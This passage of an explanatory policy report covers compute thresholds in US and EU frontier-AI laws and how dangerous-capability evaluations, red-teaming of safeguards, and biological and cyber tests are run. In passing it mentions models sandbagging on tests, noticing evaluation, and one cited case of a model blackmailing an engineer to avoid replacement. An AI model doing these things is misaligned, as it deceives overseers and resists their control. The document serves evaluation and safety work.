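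The startup would become large under the federal bill once its three-year revenue passed $50 million, which one good contract could achieve. In California, it would need more than $500 million in a single year. A company could also be large in California but not under the bill, for example if it had $600 million in yearly revenue and had spent $800 million on AI over three years.

The third developer is a firm with $5 million in revenue that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer questions about insurance. Training the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The fine-tuning takes 10^23 FLOP and costs about $140,000. None of the laws makes the firm responsible for evaluating the model's catastrophic risks. In the EU, the firm would have to use a thousand times as much compute for fine-tuning to count as a provider.

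Finally, a university trains a model from scratch with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for about $4 million. The model is below every compute threshold, so the university needs no exemption.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | Current state laws | FRONTIER Act bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | Covered | Large developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered |
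| Startup with little revenue | Covered | Large developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Covered, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Firm adapting an open model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered as a systemic-risk provider |
| University | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered as a systemic-risk provider |

### Models below the threshold

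Many of the most capable models are not over the compute threshold, although all of this assumes that they are. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

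Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic clarified this on Twitter, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The laws also count the later training, so these models might still have been covered if the figure had left it out. Because the figure includes it, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, or under the FRONTIER Act.

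Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. A company needs to have trained, or begun to train, only one model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report safety incidents apply model by model. Anthropic publishes system cards even for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, though these laws don't require it to do so for any model below the threshold.

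Nesov also guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. The formula 6 × N × D then gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about seven times the EU's threshold but below the American threshold of 10^26. Anthropic has not disclosed the actual figure, but the estimate shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. If Anthropic kept training such a model and added 10^25 FLOP with each update, the third update would become a frontier model under the American rules, though it might be only slightly more capable than the second.

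Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. He also said that laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a law covers a model unless its developer tells them.

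Compute thresholds will probably miss more high-capability models over time. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in just over two years. New models also don't always need more compute than earlier ones. GPT-5 used less in pretraining than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

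Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise it. The bill tells officials to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when raising it, which is odd because those advances are a reason to lower it. California's Department of Technology makes recommendations after a yearly review (Governor of California, 2025), but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without new legislation.

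### The case for counting compute

Compute still has advantages as a first filter. It is known in advance, it is harder to dispute than a test score, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately underperforming. It also excludes nearly every company in the world at almost no cost, which no test of dangerous capabilities can do.

The filter also works better for the first model to reach a dangerous level of capability than for later ones. The first developer to get there will often have used a great deal of compute, and everyone else may learn of the danger from its evaluation. But a rival may match the model a year later with a third of the compute, and the laws will not require that rival to test anything.

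Crossing the threshold only triggers an evaluation, so if it is set too low, some harmless models get unnecessary tests. Setting it too high could leave dangerous models untested, which is much worse given the scale of the harms these laws cover. This favours a threshold below 10^26.

### Alternatives to the present threshold

The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家, and McCandlish concedes that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold is about one-hundredth of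 the compute of leading models.

Sacks's objection would be right for a compute threshold alone, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at $2 a chip-hour, which many startups can afford. It applies much less to a rule that covers only developers with high revenue or spending as well. His comparison with leading models also looks out of date after Kaplan's disclosure, at least for Anthropic.

Another option is to measure capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but objects that perplexity doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, and that scores depend on each company's data and methods.

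Kaplan's figures support the first objection. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better). But GPT-4.5 scored lower on Anthropic's index of overall capability (137 against 149), so a limit on pretraining loss would have applied to the weaker model first.

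Kaplan prefers benchmarks that developers run after all training is complete, along with other checks. These come closer to measuring what the laws are meant to address, but a developer would have to run them before knowing whether the rules required it to evaluate the model. That is tolerable if the screening test is cheap and automatic. It is less so if companies can keep their scores down by putting little effort into the test, so someone else would have to run it or at least check it.

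A third approach would drop the model threshold and cover companies instead. Any company that spent more than, for example, $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to assess all its most capable models, however little compute each one used. The FRONTIER Act already defines this spending, but applies the definition only to companies that have crossed 10^26 FLOP. Without that compute condition, the rule would cover Anthropic's efficient models and would be much harder to escape by training with less compute.

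A rule that covers companies based on their total spending would miss a small company that distils or adapts a dangerous model for a few million dollars. It could also cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and poses no risk of a biological attack, unless the law still applied only to developers of general-purpose models. Combining the spending test with a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models would deal with most of these cases. Regulators would then need enough expertise to recognise a dangerous model that met no numerical threshold.

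## The steps of a comprehensive evaluation

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, is the most detailed official specification of a full evaluation. Under the Code, a developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before it puts a model on the EU market.

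American guidance is voluntary. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar process for deliberate misuse. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since announced a draft on a narrower subject, how to run automated benchmarks well, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers much the same subject on behalf of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, and draws on methods from the UK's AI Security Institute. It leaves out uplift studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards, which are among the hardest tests to do well. The Code and NIST's 2025 draft give more guidance on both.

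A full evaluation has about ten steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Legal definitions, past incidents, results for similar models | A list of risks to assess |
| Write threat models | The list of risks, expert advice | Who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where the model would help |
| Set thresholds | Threat models, the developer's tolerance for risk | Results that would require safeguards or stop the release |
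| Choose tests | Threat models and thresholds | Tasks that are safe to run and informative about the real harm |
| Elicit the model's abilities | The tasks, tools, a version of the model with few safeguards | The best performance that evaluators can obtain |
| Compare with baselines | Results with the model and without it | How much the model adds |
| Test the safeguards | The version meant for release, a red team | How the safeguards fail, and how often |
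| Estimate the remaining risk | All the results so far | An estimate with a range |
| Decide on release | The estimate, the thresholds, a safety margin | Release, restriction or delay |
| Repeat | Changes to the model, incidents, better test methods | An updated assessment |

### From a legal definition to a threat model

A developer must also look for risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. It can search incident databases and research papers, interview experts, and study what similar models have done. NIST suggests forecasting a planned model's abilities from those of models already in use. Such a forecast can miss an ability that no earlier model had. The Code therefore requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model without a fixed list of tasks.

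A threat model describes a risk as a sequence of events that evaluators can test. NIST's version, called a "threat profile", identifies who might misuse the AI model, which tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and what harm would follow.

Suppose a developer starts from the state laws' clause on expert-level help with weapons and considers a biological attack. The clause describes neither an attacker nor a method, so the developer talks to biosecurity experts and settles on a small group with little scientific training and modest funds as the attacker. The group would have to make a plan, obtain materials, produce a dangerous agent and release it. The model might help a great deal with some of these steps and not at all with others.

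The most common mistake in threat modeling is choosing the wrong attacker. A threat model built around novices is of little use for judging what a trained biologist could do with help on only one difficult step, so a developer generally needs several threat models for each risk. Private companies are also poorly placed to judge who is likely to attempt an attack. NIST points out that governments hold much of the relevant information, some of it too sensitive to share widely.

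### Setting thresholds before testing

Under the Code, a developer divides each of the four specified risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached.

Our hypothetical developer sets two thresholds. The model needs special safeguards if novices with it complete the hardest laboratory step at least twice as often as novices without it. With those safeguards in place, the model must not add more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of such an attack. The Code allows a developer to use risk estimates like this one alongside capability tiers.

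A threshold can be too vague to test or too high to matter, and a developer can also change it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in late 2025. All five were dated between April and September of that year, and the version numbers of four show that they had replaced earlier ones. Frequent revision is sensible in a new field, but it means a threshold binds a company only until the next version. The Code requires a record of what changed in each revision and why, which at least makes it harder to relax a threshold quietly.

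### Tests that stand in for the real harm

Evaluators use substitute tasks to measure the risk of a biological attack, because they cannot ask volunteers to carry out a real one. NIST describes several kinds of substitute, which differ in how closely they resemble the real task. Some match it almost perfectly, as when a company authorises testers to break into its own computer system. In biology, evaluators may ask people to make a harmless agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one, or to carry out a single difficult step of a longer procedure. The loosest substitutes only require similar skills, or are much easier than the real task.

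If a model fails a substitute task that is much easier than the real one, it probably cannot do the real one either, but a pass proves very little. If the substitute is harder, a model that passes can probably do the real task, but a failure proves very little. NIST adds that failure at one step is strong evidence that a model cannot complete the whole chain. This holds for a model working alone, but a human attacker may be able to do the failed step without help.

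The International Network warns that an automated benchmark may be so easy that all the leading models score near the top, or that its questions may have appeared in a model's training data. Evaluators who want automatic grading may also choose to test abilities that a machine can easily score. Judging whether a written plan would work is harder than grading a multiple-choice answer, but it is more relevant to the threat model. If another AI model does the grading, evaluators should check its judgments against those of human experts on a sample of answers.

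The hypothetical developer tests the planning step with expert-graded questions and the production step with harmless laboratory procedures. It does not test the release step, because its experts think the model would make no difference to it.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

Evaluators next try to get the best performance they can from the model, a process called "elicitation". The Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. At a minimum, evaluators must match what the attackers in the threat model could manage, and they must give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. They might write better prompts, allow more computation for each answer, train the model further on the task, or build "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. They must also try to prevent "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs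 below its ability.

Evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, so the Code gives them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they also get the model's written reasoning and the internal calculations behind its answers. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often provide models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI as well.

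The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its result. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The 67% figure is more relevant if an attacker can recognise a correct answer, and the 20% figure is more relevant if a wrong answer would ruin the attempt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported results over five attempts for some CBRN tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used flexible limits on the length of the model's work in cyber tests.

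Too much tuning can inflate a model's score, because prompts adjusted until the model does well on one set of questions may not work as well on others. The International Network recommends setting aside 20–30% of the questions for the final test and not looking at them during tuning. With a 200-question benchmark, the final test would have about 50 questions. A score of 60% on 50 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a developer with a threshold of 70% could not be confident that the model was below it.

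A high score may also come from cheating, for example if the model finds the answers online, and a low score from a software bug or from the model recognising that it is being tested. Some models mention in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but others may notice without mentioning it. Evaluators therefore need to read the test transcripts as well as the scores.

The Code describes at least 20 business days of evaluation as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Its examples of suitable qualifications for evaluators include a relevant PhD, three years of work in the field, and having designed a widely used evaluation for the risk. Teams must also have enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineering support to fix errors that lower the scores. NIST is more flexible. If attackers could put in more effort than the evaluators did, it says the developer should allow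 for that when interpreting the results.

Serious elicitation can be dangerous because it can involve giving a capable agent tools and removing its restrictions. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began during a cybersecurity test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that three US agencies have since issued voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

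### Comparing results with a baseline

Developers can run an uplift study to measure how much a model helps people do a task, but it needs many participants to detect a modest effect. If each group has 50 people, and 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, so researchers could not tell whether the model helped. They would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference.

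Evaluators must also decide what the comparison group may use. NIST recommends comparing a new model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. But the state laws' exclusion for public information does not count other foundation models as public sources. If the comparison group can use a rival's chatbot, the study may find almost no uplift from a model that still falls within the legal definition. A developer that wants to satisfy both NIST's recommendation and the state laws needs a third group with internet access but no AI.

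Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6.

In the biological example, suppose the developer combines its test results with expert judgment to produce these estimates. Each figure is the chance that the group completes a step, provided it has completed the earlier ones.

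| Step | Without the model | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Make a plan | 50% | 80% |
| Obtain materials | 20% | 30% |
| Produce the agent | 10% | 40% |
| Release it | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Multiplying down each column gives the last row. In this invented example, the model's moderate help at several steps makes the whole attack almost ten times as likely to succeed. The model also quadruples the chance of successfully producing the agent, so it has passed the developer's first threshold.

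### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

If a model had failed even the easier versions of these tasks, the developer could have ruled the risk out by arguing that the model was too weak to make an attack more likely. NIST recommends starting with cheap, automated tests for this purpose and using more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. The European Commission's text also accepts simpler methods when they can conclusively rule out a risk.

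If a model can do the dangerous task, the developer can release it safely only if its safeguards hold. Showing that they hold takes much more evidence than ruling the risk out. To rule a risk out, it may be enough to find one essential task that the model cannot do and the attacker cannot do any other way. Safeguards have to work against every phrasing of a dangerous request, in every language and through every means of access to the model, and they have to keep working after release. The developer must also stop anyone from stealing the weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Under the Code, the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the developer must test it.

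For an open-weight model, the developer must rely almost entirely on ruling out the risk, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Changes to the training data, such as leaving out dangerous biology, may last longer, but the developer then has to test whether further training could restore the missing knowledge.

Ruling out a risk depends on thorough elicitation, and better prompts or tools that appear after release may make the conclusion wrong within months. It still makes sense to start with cheap tests, because few models will need every test. But a developer should hesitate before treating an unclear result as a pass, because if the pass is wrong, it will never test the safeguards properly.

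### Testing safeguards and counting rare failures

Developers test safeguards on the version of the model they plan to release. Red-teamers might disguise a dangerous request, split it into harmless-looking parts or, if users will be able to retrain the model, retrain it themselves. NIST recommends that red-teamers have at least as much information as an attacker would, and comparable expertise and time. If that is impossible, the developer can compensate by making their task easier. Red-teamers should also have a reason to succeed, which an employee may lack if their team wants to release the model.

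Suppose they make 300 attempts and all of them fail. It is tempting to conclude that the safeguards are secure, but there is a limit to what 300 failures can prove. If each attempt has the same probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

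If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. To exclude failure rates above 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of the 300 trials had produced a failure, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a failure rate of 1% per attempt gives them a much higher chance of succeeding at least once. With ten independent attempts, the chance is 9.6%, and with 70 it is about 51%.

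The assumption that attempts are independent does not hold for real attackers, who learn from each refusal and change their approach, so a later attempt may be more likely to succeed than an earlier one. Once someone publishes a trick that works reliably, the failure rate for everyone who uses it may jump from under 1% to nearly 100%, even though the model has not changed.

Red-teamers' attempts are not independent either. If the 300 trials were 30 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and rewording made no difference, the developer has in effect done ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26% rather than 1%. Layers of protection can also fail together. If the model's training and a separate filter each miss 1% of dangerous requests, and the same disguise gets past both, the share that gets through could be close to 1%. A developer who multiplied the two figures would expect 1 in 10,000, which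 is right only if the layers fail independently.

The 3/n bound is therefore most useful for rejecting overconfident claims. A company with 300 clean trials cannot use them to show that its safeguards fail less than once in a thousand attempts, and an attacker may succeed much more often than the 1% bound suggests. Developers can learn more by also measuring how long skilled red-teamers take to find a reliable way around the safeguards, and how quickly the company can fix it. Even this testing has limits, because 10,000 curious users who each try for five minutes put in slightly more time than five red-teamers working 20 eight-hour days (800 hours).

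### Estimating the remaining risk

The developer can now put the pieces together. For the biological threat model, a simple estimate of the added risk per year is:

added risk = a × s × (P₁ − P₀)

Here, a is the number of serious attempts per year, s is the share of groups that get past the safeguards, and P₁ and P₀ are the chances of a successful attack with and without the model's help. In the table, P₁ − P₀ is 4.3 percentage points, or 0.043. The developer's experts expect one serious attempt every five years, so a is 0.2.

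With no safeguards, s is 1 and the added risk is 0.0086 a year, or about 1 in 116. The developer expects to ban any group after ten attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the upper bound from the 300 clean trials, about 9.6% of groups would get through and the added risk would fall to about 0.0008, just under the limit of 1 in 1,000. But if groups open new accounts and make 70 attempts each, about half of them would get through, and the added risk would be more than four times the limit.

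The estimate is even more sensitive to the number of attempted attacks. If one group a year tried instead of one every five years, every figure would be five times as high, and testing the model cannot show which assumption is right. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* presents methods for improving the statistical analysis of benchmark results, but the uncertainty in a benchmark score is small compared with the uncertainty about how often groups will attempt attacks.

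The Code requires an estimate of both probability and severity, but the developer can express it in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". With numerical estimates, someone who disagrees can see which number to challenge, whereas two experts can agree on "moderate" and have very different probabilities in mind. However, the figures above may give a false impression of precision.

### Deciding on release

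A developer that follows the Code may release a model only if the risks are acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and ways around the safeguards. The Code does not set a size for the margin. NIST also suggests a margin, partly because attackers keep learning after release, and advises a larger one when a risk is more severe or less certain.

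The hypothetical model fails with any reasonable safety margin, because its central risk estimate is only just below the limit and a plausible change in the attackers' behaviour would raise it well above. The developer must then restrict or delay the release, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

Suppose the developer strengthens its filter and restricts detailed biology help to vetted institutions. Now 3,000 varied attempts all fail, which lowers the upper bound to about 0.1% per attempt. At that rate, a group that made 70 attempts would have a 6.8% chance of getting through, and the added risk would be about 0.0006 a year. A widely shared trick could still defeat the safeguards completely. If the developer could detect and block it within two weeks, the trick would add about 0.0003, for a total of roughly 0.0009 a year.

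The added risk is still very close to the limit. A cautious developer might first offer the model to a small number of customers, watch for attempted misuse and expand access later. It should not publish the weights, because the safeguards would then have no effect and the added risk would return to 0.0086, more than eight times the limit.

A competitor that had set its limit at 1 in 100 could have argued for publishing the weights on the same evidence. Neither the Code nor the state laws specify a limit, so two developers can do equally careful evaluations and reach opposite decisions. In California, a large developer would risk a penalty for publishing the weights if its published framework contained the stricter limit, but not if it contained the looser one.

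### Repeating the evaluation and reusing results

An evaluation describes a model at one point in time. The Code requires a new assessment if there is good reason to think the old one no longer justifies the release. Such reasons can include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident or the discovery of a better test. A developer that materially changes its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

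Between full assessments, the Code calls for lighter tests at points the developer has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. A template framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets trigger points for both the lighter and the full evaluations. Testing during development gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. If the developer waits until the week before launch, a bad result means either a delay or pressure to explain it away.

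The Code lets developers skip parts of the process, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or have any known difference that would make it materially more dangerous. It must also score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify.

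This saves work on small and specialised versions of a model, but it depends on the original assessment being sound. A reference model must normally have gone through the full process, which should stop developers from comparing each model only with the previous one in a long chain of small increases. However, the Code also accepts as reference models those that were on the market before its publication in July 2025, if there is no reasonable ground to think their risks unacceptable. Some of those models may never have been evaluated to the Code's standard.

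If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because researchers find a dangerous ability that the first tests missed, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the discovery also gives the developer reason to think the newer model's risks are unacceptable.

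## Testing for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

The American laws describe three ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe: by assisting with a weapon, by carrying out an attack or crime without supervision, or by evading control. Evaluators test for weapons and cyberattack risks mainly by measuring what a model can do. The risk of losing control also depends on what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. This tendency is harder to measure because a model may misbehave only rarely, or only when nobody seems to be checking.

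### Written tests of biological knowledge

The cheapest way to test for help with a biological weapon is a written exam. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts developed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test therefore measures practical knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Because 172 questions require images, a developer that tests a model on text alone uses only the other 107, and the model's score is not comparable with one for the full test.

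Evaluators compare models with experts who answer questions in their own specialties. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026). A high score shows that a model can give the kind of advice an experienced colleague might give someone stuck halfway through an experiment. The test doesn't measure whether a novice would know what to ask or could follow the answer.

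An uplift trial comes closer to settling this because it tests people using the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that participants planning weapons-related tasks in a 2025 trial succeeded 2.5 times as often with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards even though the result was just below its threshold for them. A ratio like this means little without the comparison group's success rate. An increase from 30% to 75% would be far more alarming than one from 2% to 5%, though both are 2.5-fold.

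*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, some with language models and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

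### Novices in a laboratory

All of that work took place on a screen, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. They had no instructor or written protocol, and the people who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

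The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

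The trial is weak evidence that models do not help, because few people finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

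To measure partial progress, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of those steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate. Combining the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. A developer whose threshold was a doubling of novices' success could not tell from these numbers whether a model had crossed it.

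The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

### Why written and laboratory results disagree

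The studies disagree partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

Novices also struggle to recognise a bad answer. In the trial's task on assembling DNA, the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but they were no more likely to ask for the right materials. An expert might have spotted these mistakes. Experts word the questions in a written test, so the model gets a precise description of the problem that a novice may be unable to give.

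Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Zhang found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, which suggests that the novices did not use them fully. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

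Researchers can also detect a moderate effect much more easily in a written study than in a laboratory one, because each person answers many questions, whereas a laboratory participant either completes the whole sequence or does not.

The laboratory trial is better evidence about untrained attackers, and written tests are more useful for ruling out a risk cheaply. A high score on a written test matters more if the threat model involves a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may lack only one piece of knowledge.

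These studies all concern biology, although the laws put chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same clause. A developer can use the same kinds of test for chemical weapons, but the results for biology do not apply to them because the skills and obstacles are different. For example, a chemical does not reproduce, so an attacker's access to materials may matter more than their knowledge.

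### Cyberattack: puzzles and simulated networks

Cyber evaluators can let a model attack a real computer that they own, so they don't need a harmless substitute as biologists do. Their most common test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find a hidden string of text, the "flag", by exploiting a weakness in a system. A program can check the answer, so evaluators can run hundreds of attempts.

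Models have improved quickly on these tasks. GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks by difficulty. Every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, as The Decoder reports, and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest level that spring.

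AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later solved all six of the longest tasks, estimated at more than eight hours each, on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the 80% length.

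Real attacks involve many steps across many machines, so evaluators also build "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

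These results depend heavily on how much computing evaluators allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor improved performance by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a small budget may therefore still succeed for an attacker who can spend more on computing.

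### The Zero Energy test

The Last Ones had weak defences and a route its designers had planted. AISI spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. The simulated company has separate office, administrator and research networks, and software that detects malicious activity. The model must obtain a credential that gives administrative control of the research systems.

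On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

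The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%, the lower 95% bound. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI tested only one.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
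- No security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- An important Windows protection was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside.

Because of the router error, the models in effect began with a foothold inside the network, though without any passwords. The test therefore shows what they could do after getting in, but gives little evidence that they could have got in by themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

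The test was also harder because AISI ran it with the internet off, so the models could not look anything up, and no human guided them. AISI regards the results as a minimum. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

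| Test | What the model must do | Result | Have models outgrown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's basic tasks | Exploit a single weakness | All leading models solve every task | Yes |
| AISI's longest single tasks | Finish work estimated at 8 to 12 hours for an expert | Mythos Preview solves all six every time | Yes, for the strongest models |
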